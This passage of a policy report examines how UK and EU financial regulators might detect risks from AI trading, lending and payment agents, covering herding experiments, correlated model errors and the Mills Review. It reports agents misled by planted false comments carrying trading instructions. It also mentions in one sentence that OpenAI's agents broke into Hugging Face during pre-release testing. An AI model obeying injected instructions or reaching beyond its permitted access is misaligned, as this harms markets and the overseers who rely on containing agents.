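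In the first version, traders always do best by following their own hint. In the second, the price adjusts so slowly that traders sometimes do better by following the crowd.

| Share of decisions | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their own hint, first version | 46% | 61% |
| Followed their own hint, second version | 51% | 97% |
| Traded the same way whatever the hint, first version | 19% | 9% |
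| Traded the same way whatever the hint, second version | 12% | 0% |

The AI agents never followed the crowd. When they disregarded their hints, they mistakenly traded against the crowd. Suppose the first two traders buy, which raises the price from 50 to about 84. A third trader should value the asset at about 93 and buy if its hint is good, or value it at 70 and sell if its hint is bad. But in almost two thirds of their explanations, the AI agents worked out the value from their own hint alone. That gives 70 for a good hint and 30 for a bad one, so an agent that does this sells at 84 either way.

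The agents changed their behaviour once the researchers told them when following the crowd would be profitable. In the second version, they then herded in 47 per cent of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. An investment firm would want the more profitable agent, so the low rate of herding may not last once firms tune these models for trading.

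Hansen and Lee also changed the colours of the hints. When red meant good news and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards, which made a quarter of all decisions wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, handled the change. If several banks had been using the older model, they would all have bought on bad news without copying one another.

### More capable models behaved more alike

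Andrew Lo, one of the two economists who explained the hedge fund losses of August 2007, has since studied this kind of shared mistake with Ross, So and colleagues. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), they asked seven language models to trade in 64 invented situations. They removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how similar the remainder was across models.

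This matters because independent mistakes mostly cancel out in a large market and shared ones don't. If N agents each have a remainder with variance σ², and the average correlation between any two of them is ρ, then

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second, which doesn't depend on N. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010. A hundred independent agents would have reduced the variance to 0.0002, but a hundred agents as similar as these would reduce it only to about 0.010, and a million would reduce it little further.

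Pairs of models that scored higher on general ability tests behaved more alike, and whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from a wider range of suppliers would not address the main cause of the similarity.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and at most four of those pairs can have shared a supplier, so the study could easily have missed an effect of sharing one. More capable models may also make smaller mistakes, which would offset some of the harm from making them together. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a bank's models will make independent errors because they come from three different suppliers.

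The researchers then put AI agents into a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the information was accurate, prices followed the true value more closely as the share of AI agents grew.

In another version, every agent received eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When the true value rose to 120 and the price was still near 100, the right decision was to buy, but an agent that believed the comments would put the value below 100 and sell. In a market of only AI agents, the average pricing error reached five to seven times its level in a market of only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction 42 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

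The comments were unusually persuasive because they all agreed and included instructions to trade on the lower value. The experiment therefore partly measured obedience. It also had no human traders for comparison, and people who heard the same story from eight sources might have sold too.

### Why both findings can be right

Hansen and Lee tested whether agents copy the crowd. They gave each agent its own hint, so agents that relied on their own information often acted differently from one another. Ross and colleagues tested whether agents reason alike. They gave every agent the same false comments, and agents that never looked at anyone else's trades still sold together. Hansen and Lee explicitly left aside the risk of many firms relying on similar models.

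A supervisor could therefore look for copying, find very little, and wrongly conclude that AI had made the market safer. Copying leaves a trail because one trader moves first and others follow, but agents that reach the same conclusion from the same news may act in the same second, with no leader to identify.

Real agents probably get both kinds of information. A bank has its own clients and research, but it also reads the same company accounts, news and analysts' ratings as its rivals. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that language models agreed with analysts' ratings much more often when the ratings were in the prompt, with many averaging above 90 per cent. The analysts may have been right, so agreement is not necessarily a mistake. But if a popular rating is wrong, agents at many firms could repeat it.

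Similar designs may also spread. EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation* describes agents that JPMorgan built on OpenAI and Anthropic models. They sort economic conditions into types such as "stagflation" and "risk-off", then choose investments that suit those conditions. If ten banks ran such agents, the same bad news might lead them all to classify conditions as "risk-off" and sell shares at the same time, each for a defensible reason. So far JPMorgan has tested its agents on historical data.

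### Project Logos and the trouble with artificial traders

In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, began a simulation with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) explains that language models will act as portfolio managers in an artificial market, alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The three institutions will compare how the two types allocate money. They want to know how the language models interpret information and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated.

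A poster for BIS's *Project Logos* adds that the project will examine whether the agents amplify trouble under stress, and will explore ways to change their behaviour. The planned outputs are a proof of concept and a report. Neither had appeared by early December, and the project was still under way.

How much such a simulation can reveal depends on what its artificial traders represent. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran a classic experiment known for producing bubbles. Traders could buy an asset that paid 0.7 units a round on average, or keep cash that earned 5 per cent. Any trader could therefore calculate that the asset was worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 units throughout.

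People still bid the price above the true value of 14. The average price across nineteen human markets was typically about 21 units away from that value. With twenty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the price was typically less than one unit away, and with GPT-3.5, the least accurate of the six models, it was about five. These distances are the square roots of the mean squared errors in the paper. Markets that mixed all six models stayed near 14 in two runs out of three and had a modest bubble in the third.

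Henning and colleagues warn against using language models to stand in for human traders. The models they used are now old, and more capable ones might imitate people better if asked. But a central bank that used language models to simulate whether a panic would spread through a market could get a reassuring answer simply because the simulation left out the people who panic.

Project Logos mostly avoids this problem because it uses language models to study language models. But its fixed-rule managers are not people, so the comparison cannot show how AI agents and frightened humans would affect one another. For example, the agents might not react to a rumour until human selling pushed prices low enough to breach the agents' risk limits, and then all the agents might sell.

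Language models can imitate a professional quite well, even if they imitate crowds poorly. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai gave ChatGPT the job of managing a bank's payments during the day, and it closely reproduced key parts of a cautious cash manager's behavior. That caution may be a problem here too. It is prudent for one bank to delay payments to protect its cash, but if every bank's agent does so in the same hour, each bank is left waiting for money that the others are holding.

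If markets come to depend on AI agents, past crises will be less useful for predicting the next one. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that these agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to anticipate the agents. He proposes keeping some markets separate so that people could still run them if the others failed. His argument is theoretical, but simulations like Project Logos could test part of it.

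### What the FCA could find in its own data

The FCA could find from its trade reports that thirty firms sold the same bond within a minute. But people also sell together when they hear bad news. To tell whether AI was responsible, the FCA would need to know which firms had used agents, which models those agents ran on and what they had read, and trade reports do not contain all of this.

A supervisor may also be unable to see that AI agents share the same reasoning until their information is wrong. In Ross and colleagues' market, AI agents made prices more accurate as long as their information was good. A supervisor watching that market would have seen it improve with every new agent and had no bad results to investigate before the false comments arrived. Supervisors took similar false comfort from value at risk before 2007.

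Regulators probably still have time to prepare for AI agents in trading. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders at large investment firms think AI agents capable of replacing them are "a long way off". The traders have an interest in that view, but it fits the low figures for trading agents in the 2026 Bank and FCA survey.

Harm in lending could arise from less advanced AI, because a scoring model can exclude people without being an agent. The FCA could compare approval rates across lenders, but even a complete set of rates would not show whether the same people were being refused everywhere. To find out, someone would have to match individual applicants across lenders, including those who never became customers of any lender.

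## Do regulators themselves think their existing frameworks are enough?

A regulator is unlikely to match refused applicants across lenders unless it thinks its existing methods could miss them. In Britain, MPs and financial regulators argued for much of 2026 about whether the regulators' existing methods were good enough for AI.

### The charge of "wait and see"

The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA of taking a "wait and see" approach. The committee, a cross-party group of MPs, wanted the FCA to issue guidance by the end of 2026 on how its existing rules apply to AI, and the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. It also wanted the Treasury to start using the Critical Third Parties regime, which gives UK regulators powers over suppliers whose failure could threaten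 the financial system, and to bring the major AI and cloud companies into it by the end of 2026.

At the Treasury Committee's hearing in October 2025, its chair, Meg Hillier, asked whether the regulators knew what they were looking for or were waiting for something to go wrong. A few questions later, Tom Mutton of the Bank said it was hard to put "all the emphasis on prevention and detection". He said some errors would always get through, so regulators also had to think about accountability and recovery. That is sensible for an outage, which everyone notices at once. It helps less with a harm that nobody has noticed, because recovery can't start until someone does.

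The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA all rejected the "wait and see" label in replies the committee released on 16 April, according to *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (Wiles, 2026). The Treasury disputed that the framework was ineffective. The FCA said its rules on conduct, governance and consumer protection already covered AI. But it welcomed the government's plan to bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act, so it did not oppose all new law (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

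Writing for the Bank, Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, listed several years of work, including a discussion paper in 2022, principles for managing banks' models in 2023, the AI survey, the consortium with industry, and round tables with banks and insurers. The list shows that the Bank was doing something, but most of it consists of studying AI and talking to firms about it. The Bank and MPs could reasonably disagree about whether that was monitoring or just waiting.

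Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise the one the MPs had asked for. The Bank was instead analysing how AI might affect the economy and financial markets, adding AI to its tests of cyber attacks and outages, and working on simulations of trading agents.

The MPs' complaint about suppliers was stronger. Mutton had told them that the Bank had paid close attention to the problem since 2017, at first because of cloud computing. In 2021 the Financial Policy Committee concluded that it mattered for financial stability and asked for new powers. The regime has been in place since 2024, but in April 2026 the Treasury was still gathering evidence and had not designated any companies. It expected to make its first decisions that year. The regulators had seen the risk early, but nine years later they still weren't overseeing any supplier under the regime.

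### The case for keeping the rules

The regulators' best argument is that existing duties already cover AI. A bank that starts using an AI agent tomorrow will owe its customers the same care as today, and the FCA can act on a failure without waiting for Parliament. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Financial Policy Committee, told the Treasury Committee that this approach is especially useful while the technology is uncertain. Firms know what regulators expect, and those expectations don't change with the technology.

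Broad duties can also work without a court case. David Geale of the FCA gave the example of savings accounts. The FCA told firms they weren't explaining customers' options clearly enough, and many people then moved money out of instant-access accounts they didn't need. The FCA didn't have to take enforcement action. Writing a detailed rule on how to describe savings accounts might have taken longer than fixing the problem did.

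Detailed rules also go out of date quickly. Jessica Rusu said that the FCA could have followed other countries and written a rule that it would now be reconsidering. For example, she said, a regulator might have wanted to keep AI out of lending decisions altogether. The FCA has since seen AI give some customers better results, and more data can help someone with a well-paid job who lives in a postcode that lenders used to avoid. In the FCA-commissioned review *AI and the future of retail financial services*, Mills (2026) counted more than 20 leading AI models released since the work began in late 2025. A rule written for the chatbots of 2023 would probably have barely covered agents that move money.

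Firms mostly agree. Mills received 140 written submissions and reports that respondents did not want to change the system, and that no firm wanted a different model of accountability for senior managers. They wanted to know how the present rules apply to AI. But according to TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, the industry body's members disagreed about whether the FCA should publish examples, and some insisted that any clarification must not "harden into de facto prescriptive rules". The FCA took a similar position in a June blog post quoted by FOW (2026), ruling out new regulations for AI and promising examples of good and poor practice.

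This is a strong case against rewriting the duties, but less convincing evidence that regulators will notice new risks. Firms can judge whether a rule is clear and what it costs them, but they cannot judge whether the FCA could spot a pattern across 200 of their competitors. They also have an interest in avoiding new obligations. Support was not unanimous, either. Mortgage Solutions' *Consumer Duty and SMCR already able to manage AI advice risks* (2025) reported that some respondents had asked the FCA for defined standards on transparency, suitability and liability for AI advice. The FCA replied that its existing frameworks could handle the risks.

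The argument that rules become dated also applies more to some rules than others. A rule on how to test a language model may be obsolete within a year, but a requirement to tell the FCA which supplier's model makes which decisions would probably last much longer.

### What the regulators foresaw

Hall had warned about AI trading agents in a speech in May 2024, when hardly any firms let AI trade by itself. He worried that programs that learn to trade could make markets more fragile and more likely to move together. The programs might even learn to amplify shocks, because volatile markets can be profitable.

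In his 2025 testimony to the Treasury Committee, Hall described two ways that trading agents could cause a crisis. In one, a firm adopts an agent with a flaw that appears only when market conditions change. Its managers might find the flaw by testing the model, and an off switch could limit the damage.

In the other, the agents value assets accurately, make a great deal of money and drive out traders who don't use them, until most of the market depends on one kind of model. Prices become more accurate, but the market becomes more fragile. Hall compared this to Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998 after Russia defaulted on its debt. In Hall's account, the fund's positions were far too large to survive a period when prices moved away from fair value, even though its model was not wrong.

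In this second case, a supervisor who inspected each firm would find good models, good profits and nothing to correct. The warning sign would be a loss of variety across the market, which Hall called "quite hard for us to monitor", though he thought regulators had to monitor it anyway.

Chris Coghlan, one of the MPs, was reminded of 2007, when he audited models of complex mortgage investments at a New York bank. He told the witnesses that he "didn't have a clue" what was in them. Hall replied that those investments had earned high ratings because their designers assumed that mortgages in different parts of America would not default together. Some banks got that assumption wrong and didn't realise how much depended on it. An AI model could similarly contain a factor that hardly matters for years and then matters enormously. Hall suggested using AI to search for the conditions in which a model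 would fail.

So the regulators have been good at foreseeing trouble, but they have less evidence about whether it has started. In April 2026 the Financial Policy Committee concluded that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system, but that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly", according to Breeden. It asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on agents in payments and financial markets. The conclusion fits the survey later that year, which found that few firms used agents for trades or payments. But if Hall is right about the second kind of crisis, the committee would need to know how similar the agents are as well as how many firms use them.

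### Breeden's speech in June

In April the Bank defended its approach as flexible and effective. Three months later, at a European Central Bank conference in Portugal, the same deputy governor was more openly doubtful. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that regulators must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules are still sufficient. Breeden added that more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements might be necessary.

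Breeden also called it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does. If an agent makes 2,000 small payments a day and a person takes half a minute to check each one, the checking takes almost 17 hours. A bank could employ more checkers, but that would remove much of the saving from using an agent, and letting them skim would defeat much of the purpose of checking.

The April letter had already promised to keep the technology-neutral approach under review, so the speech was not a complete change of mind. AI had also advanced since the letter. Breeden described major progress that spring in models that find weaknesses in software, and admitted that it had surprised the Bank. She said the question for financial stability had broadened from whether firms can use models well to whether the system can observe and contain what the models do. She raised the possibility of market-wide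 circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI.

The authorities already accept that payment rules may have to change. Someone has to decide how a customer gives an AI agent permission to make many purchases, and who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing. The Treasury planned to consult on how payment regulation should adapt to agents. Mills says more directly that existing payment frameworks assume human approval and do not fit payments that an agent makes by itself.

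### Where the Mills Review expects strain

The Mills Review appeared on 6 July, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026). It sets out five numbered levels of autonomy, each defined by the human's role, from operator to observer. Savings can illustrate every level.

1. As an operator, a customer asks AI to summarise the terms of a savings account.
2. As a collaborator, the customer compares accounts together with the AI.
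3. As a consultant, the customer states preferences while the AI draws up a plan for switching.
4. As an approver, the customer signs off a transfer that the AI has prepared.
5. As an observer, the customer sets limits in advance, and the AI moves the money and keeps a log.

Mills then judges how well five parts of UK regulation would work at each level. Operational resilience here means the Critical Third Parties regime and the rules that require firms to keep important services running. The advice boundary separates regulated personal recommendations from general guidance.

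| | 1. Operator | 2. Collaborator | 3. Consultant | 4. Approver | 5. Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Works | Works | Works | More complex | Under pressure |
| Consumer Duty | Works | Works | Works | More complex | Under pressure |
| Advice boundary | Works | Works | More complex | Under pressure | Firms may exploit gaps |
| Regulatory perimeter | Works | More complex | Pressure emerging | Under pressure | May no longer fit |
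| Operational resilience | More complex | More complex | More complex | Under pressure | Possible system-wide failure |

When the FCA publicly defends its existing framework, it relies most on the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty, which are also the framework's strongest parts. They become harder to apply when people stop making individual decisions. A manager may be clearly accountable for an AI agent but struggle to show meaningful control over it. A firm may struggle to show that a customer understood thousands of small decisions that the customer never saw.

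The limited reach of the regulatory perimeter becomes a problem sooner, because a general-purpose chatbot can influence people's finances without moving any money. In the review's consumer research, around 26 per cent of people trusted tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Few realised that the usual routes to compensation would not apply.

The table's levels are judgements rather than measurements, and it is hard to tell which level firms have reached. In the 2026 survey, agents at nearly half of firms could carry out actions within predefined rules. This is close to the review's description of level 5, in which AI acts within limits that people set beforehand. But many of those actions are probably minor and easy to reverse, and hardly any firms had agents that could act with little human involvement, which makes level 5 look remote. A regulator that waits for firms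 to reach level 5 may find that the firms disagree about whether they have reached it.

### Can a sound framework miss system-wide harm?

The Mills Review finds that the overall framework "remains sound". It also warns that relying on the same few suppliers exposes firms to the same failures, that automation spreads harm between firms, and that complexity hides the build-up of risk. It says that "none of it is visible firm by firm", although firm-by-firm supervision remains the foundation of the FCA's model.

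The two statements are consistent if "framework" means the duties that firms owe, because those duties can be right even when supervisors lack the tools to detect breaches. To improve detection, the review proposes AI tools that would help supervisors look for patterns across firms.

But some system-wide harms can occur without any firm breaking a rule. If three lenders use the same model and refuse the same applicants, each may have met every duty it owes. A supervisor with perfect data would then see the harm but find no firm at fault. Mills partly concedes this in the review's conclusion, saying that regulators may lack the tools to deal with harm that spreads across firms and asking them to consider "additional powers". The conclusion also describes the foundations as sound "where AI supports human decisions". This claim is much narrower than the one in the summary and roughly matches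 the first three levels.

The FCA's board commissioned the review, and Sheldon Mills, who calls himself "an almost former regulator", was proud to have helped build the Consumer Duty. A reader might therefore give more weight to the criticisms, which were less comfortable to make, than to the verdict on the Duty, though that verdict could still be right.

The review's autonomy levels could also be misleading. It recommends tracking how firms move towards greater autonomy, but shared failures don't depend much on autonomy. Its table shows operational resilience becoming more complex from level 1, when AI is only a tool, because firms already depend on a few suppliers. A thousand mortgage advisers who consult the same faulty model could all make the same mistake while personally approving every decision, and they would count as low-autonomy users on the review's scale.

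### Model guidance in the United States

American regulators also rely on broad guidance and on questioning banks. In April 2026 they revised their guidance on model risk in a letter, SR 26-2. Under such guidance, a bank should generally have independent staff test a model before relying on it, and should keep checking it afterwards. Mills warns that traditional one-off checks don't always work well for general-purpose AI, whose behaviour can change over time or surprise its users.

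Anand and colleagues reported that by October 2026, American regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The revised guidance had apparently not resolved this question for the regulators.

### The FCA's guidance arrives

The FCA published its examples of good and poor practice on 19 October, ten weeks before the MPs' deadline. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), they are meant to help firms apply the existing framework, so the FCA kept to the position it had taken in April. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the FCA also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers. A week later, the Bank and FCA survey supported this warning by showing how heavily firms relied on their suppliers' assurances.

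The FCA followed with a separate statement on agents on 24 November. It reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026) and told them to communicate transparently (O’Hanlon, *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations*, 2026). Guidance like this may lead firms to check their agents more carefully, but the FCA will learn what firms find only if they report it or a supervisor asks.

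The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. This makes sense because technology providers and platforms may build the agents or make them available to customers. But the FCA can't supervise a technology company as it would a bank if the company carries out no regulated activity.

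## Would rules written specifically for AI reveal new risks sooner?

The FCA has ruled out new regulations for AI, while the EU has passed a long AI law. A rule can cover a harm without anyone knowing the harm is happening, as the Dutch benefits case showed. So comparing the two approaches means looking at how much information each would give regulators, as well as the usual question of which leaves fewer gaps in the law.

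### What neutrality is meant to achieve

Technology neutrality became a popular slogan of internet policy in the 1990s. Chris Reed, who later led the 2026 paper on autonomous AI, found in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007) that its supporters used the term in several senses. Paul Ohm, an American law professor, lists three aims Reed identified in Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010): making laws last, treating online and offline activity alike, and encouraging people to adopt the technology.

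Reed later drew a distinction that matters for AI agents, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. A legislator can try to word a rule so that it applies equally well to any technology, or can aim for rules that don't discriminate between technologies and remain effective as new ones appear. A rule with neutral wording may still work badly for a new technology. Early court cases, for example, treated internet providers like newspaper publishers and made them fully liable for defamatory material that other people had posted, so getting the same result online required a different rule.

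Koops (2006) writes in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* that abstract laws last longer than concrete ones but make it less clear what people may do. Koops suggests mixing the two and reviewing them periodically. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, separates four problems that new technology causes for law. It may require a new rule, make it unclear how an old rule applies, make an old rule too broad or too narrow, or make a rule obsolete.

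These problems all concern how well a rule fits a technology, not how a regulator would find out that somebody had broken a rule that fits perfectly.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues for relying on general law rather than AI-specific bills. The US Congress of 2023–24 alone produced over 150 such bills. Dickinson argues that legislators who act early have to guess where a technology is going, and end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized". Dickinson would rather let judges apply old principles, such as those on fraud and negligence, one case at a time. This is a reasonable way to decide who is liable for a harm but a poor way to discover new harms, because a court hears about a harm only after a victim has noticed it, worked out who caused it and decided to sue.

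Dickinson also argues that officials cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing facts they would need to write good detailed rules. This may be true, but it is also a reason to make firms report some of those facts. Regulators could require banks to report which AI agents they use without anyone having to predict what will go wrong.

### Can an outdated rule raise the alarm?

Ohm argues that laws on government surveillance should usually name the technology they cover, because such laws stop applying when the technology changes and legislators then have to reconsider them.

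A US law of 1986, for example, let investigators use devices that recorded the "numbers dialed" on a telephone line. The law continued to work as people moved from landlines to cordless phones and then mobiles. In Ohm's reading it did not extend to the internet, so the Justice Department had to ask Congress for new powers. Congress refused the first few times and agreed in 2001, after the attacks of September 11. Ohm calls this a "technology sunset", because the law ran out when circumstances had changed enough to justify a new debate, rather than on a fixed date. Ohm thinks the timing was close to ideal, since the share of American households with internet access had risen from 18 per cent in 1997 to 41.5 per cent in 2000. If the original law had been neutral, Congress would probably have paid the subject less attention.

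This doesn't always work. The "numbers dialed" wording came from the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, and Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) calls other parts of the same Act decades out of date. The Act's drafters meant it to accommodate new technology, so it isn't a pure test of Ohm's idea, but Congress can evidently leave an old law alone for a very long time.

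Applying the idea to banks raises a bigger difficulty. The Justice Department went to Congress because it wanted to do something and lacked clear permission. A bank usually needs no permission to launch a new tool. If Parliament had passed a law about chatbots in 2023, and a bank then launched a savings agent that the law did not cover, the bank would have had no reason to tell anyone.

An outdated rule helps a regulator learn about new uses of AI only if it lists the permitted uses and requires firms to apply to the regulator for any others. The regulator would then learn about new products before their launch, but many harmless products would be delayed. That delay might be justified for agents that can move large sums without approval, but hardly for one that sorts a customer's receipts.

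Even Ohm accepts that technology-specific laws need technology-neutral ones as a backstop. For example, American investigators who use a new surveillance tool must still respect the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. The Consumer Duty is a similar backstop in UK finance.

Linford's *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (2016) summarises and responds to Brad Greenberg's related case against neutrality in copyright law. Greenberg points out that legislators are bad at predicting technology, and worse at predicting the harm an old rule will do when applied to a new technology. They also wrongly assume that neutral laws need no updating, so inventors and copyright owners spend years in court over cases that the law never clearly covered. Greenberg would list categories of technology in the statute and have an expert agency decide whether each new technology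 belongs in one.

Linford agrees with much of this account of the problem but doubts the proposed solution. It would replace one vague boundary with several, and judges would have to compare each new device with every category that might fit. A list of AI systems would create the same difficulty. Firms would often be the first to decide which category their products belonged in, and Snap's four mistaken risk assessments suggest that relying on their judgment is risky.

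### New Zealand's leaky buildings

Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, argues that rules about results work only if somebody can measure the results. The measurement also has to come early enough to be useful, and in New Zealand's building industry it came too late.

A 1991 law introduced a national building code based on performance. Outside walls had to keep out water that could cause damage, and the structure of a house generally had to last at least 50 years. Builders could use an officially approved method or convince the local council or a private certifier that another method would work as well. During the 1990s, many of them built houses with smooth plastered walls and little or no roof overhang. They often fixed the cladding directly to the wooden frame, with no gap behind it. Rain that got in through cracks could not drain away, and because much of the wood was untreated pine,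 the frames rotted inside the walls.

The code required houses to stay dry. An inspector visiting a newly finished house would have found it dry, but nobody could observe for years whether it would stay that way, so the inspector's approval was a prediction. Building surveyors were warning of the problem by the late 1990s. The official inquiry, led by Don Hunn, reported in 2002, about a decade after the code took effect. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that the problem affected around 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

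New Zealand then made its requirements more specific by bringing back treated timber and requiring a drainage gap behind the cladding in riskier designs. An inspector can check for the gap before the builders close up the wall.

Fashion, poor workmanship and competition among private certifiers contributed to New Zealand's disaster, along with the performance code. Vancouver had a very similar disaster under a more prescriptive code, which suggests that detailed rules help only if they include the right details. Vancouver's public inquiry first reported in 1998, four years before New Zealand's, so a regulator that followed building failures abroad could have had an early warning.

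Official examples didn't protect New Zealand either. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) notes that performance standards can be hard for small companies to apply, so some regulators give examples of technologies that comply. New Zealand did this, and from 1998 its approved methods allowed untreated pine. Examples help small firms, but if one is wrong, many firms may copy the mistake. The FCA's examples of good practice on AI carry some of the same risk.

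Financial products differ in how soon their results appear. If an AI agent sends a payment to the wrong person, the customer can see it on the next statement. If an agent gives a 30-year-old slightly bad pension advice, the customer may not find out until retirement. For pensions, a supervisor would need something to inspect now, such as how the firm tested the agent and what the agent recommended to different customers. The EU's algorithmic trading rules are a precedent for asking firms about their testing.

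### What the EU's AI Act would reveal

The AI Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few uses, places demanding duties on a list of high-risk ones, requires some systems to disclose that they are AI, and leaves most others alone. In finance, the high-risk list covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, such as the language models that companies build agents on.

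The EU delayed the timetable in 2026, largely because the technical standards companies would need were not ready. The duties for listed high-risk uses were due in August 2026 and now start in December 2027. For AI built into products such as lifts and toys, they start in August 2028. So most of the duties that could help a financial supervisor do not apply yet.

| Duty | What a regulator could learn | In force in December 2026? |
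|---|---|---|
| Register high-risk systems in an EU database | Which systems are on the market | No |
| Keep automatic logs | What a system did before a failure | No |
| Monitor high-risk systems after release | Faults that recur across a developer's customers | No |
| Report serious incidents with high-risk systems | Individual failures, normally within 15 days | No |
| Test the most powerful general-purpose models and report serious incidents | Dangerous abilities and failures in models that many firms share | Yes |

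The monitoring duty would add the most to what a neutral regulator knows. It requires a developer to collect and analyse information about how its system performs for the firms that use it, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. If ten banks bought the same credit-scoring system, each would see only its own odd refusals, while the developer might see those at all ten banks. A neutral regulator can ask each bank about its results but has no routine way to get the developer's information.

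Logs are less useful for detection, because firms keep them and a regulator has to know when to ask for them. They would help more with tracing a cause afterwards and searching for a pattern that somebody has already described.

The duties on general-purpose models already apply, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model and give information to the companies that build on it. Reed and colleagues point out that this information is bound to be generic. A developer can describe known biases in the training data, but probably cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess risks to society at large and report serious incidents.

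Those reports go to the Commission's AI Office, not to financial supervisors, and the FCA has no right to them because the UK is outside the EU. The Act also generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it may not require reports of some of the most revealing incidents. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during such testing.

For banks, the Act relies partly on technology-neutral regulation. It makes financial regulators responsible for supervising much of banks' high-risk AI, and a bank that follows the existing rules on internal governance counts as having met the Act's duty to monitor a high-risk system it uses. A European supervisor could therefore read much the same documents as before, with new information coming mainly from developers.

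### Too wide and too narrow

Reed and colleagues criticise the Act's list as too wide because it fixes the same procedures for very different uses. A requirement suited to credit scoring may make no sense for moderating posts on a social network. They also find the list too narrow because it omits risks that nobody anticipated in 2024. Their example is AI that makes deepfakes, which doesn't fit neatly into the high-risk categories even though it now produces harmful material on a large scale.

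They add that detailed procedures turn compliance into box-ticking. An official can check whether a company tested its system and filed the right documents without judging whether any of this made the system safer, which depends on how well legislators chose the requirements.

The narrowness matters more for detection. In the invented example of 200 firms, the regulator learned of about 2 per cent of occurrences and needed five reports to recognise the pattern, which took about 250 occurrences. If a reporting duty for listed uses raised that share to 50 per cent, the regulator would recognise a fault in a credit-scoring system after about 10 occurrences (5 ÷ 0.5). It would still need about 250 occurrences to recognise the same fault in a savings agent, which is not on the list.

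Even for a listed use, the Act would help only if the harm counted as serious. Its definition includes death, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A few hundred bounced direct debits would probably not qualify, though discrimination against borrowers might.

Overly broad rules could also slow detection if officials have to read thousands of routine filings to find the important one. But mostly they cost firms money, which is a separate problem from detecting risks late.

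The Commission can add some uses to the high-risk list and must review the list every year, but somebody has to notice that a use is risky before the Commission can add it. The Act also requires a firm to stop using a high-risk system when it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, whether or not anyone had foreseen that risk. Reed and colleagues describe this duty as absolute, unlike most of the Act's others. It works rather like a technology-neutral duty inside a technology-specific law, although it too applies only to systems on the list.

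### How the two approaches compare

The comparison depends on what is new about the risk. The table assumes that the AI Act's delayed duties are in force.

| What is new | Neutral duties | AI-specific duties |
|---|---|---|
| The cause of a familiar harm | Good at showing the harm, often poor at showing the cause | Could identify the cause if the use is listed |
| The speed or scale of a familiar harm | Cover the harm, but complaint figures arrive months later | Faster, but 15 days is too slow for a bank run |
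| The harm itself, which fits no category | Let the regulator act once somebody describes the harm | Also likely to miss it, though logs would allow a search afterwards |
| The way the harm stays out of the usual figures | Weak, because each firm's results look normal | Better, if developers monitor all their customers or regulators know who shares a model |

AI-specific duties work best when problems at several firms have the same hidden cause. If three lenders refuse the same applicants because they use the same model, their refusal rates won't reveal the shared model, but with a list of which lenders use which model, the FCA would at least know where to look. Technology-neutral duties work better for a product that legislators forgot to list, as long as someone can notice or measure the harm. Neither works well for a harm like people gradually losing the ability to manage their own money,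 because no one has decided what to measure.

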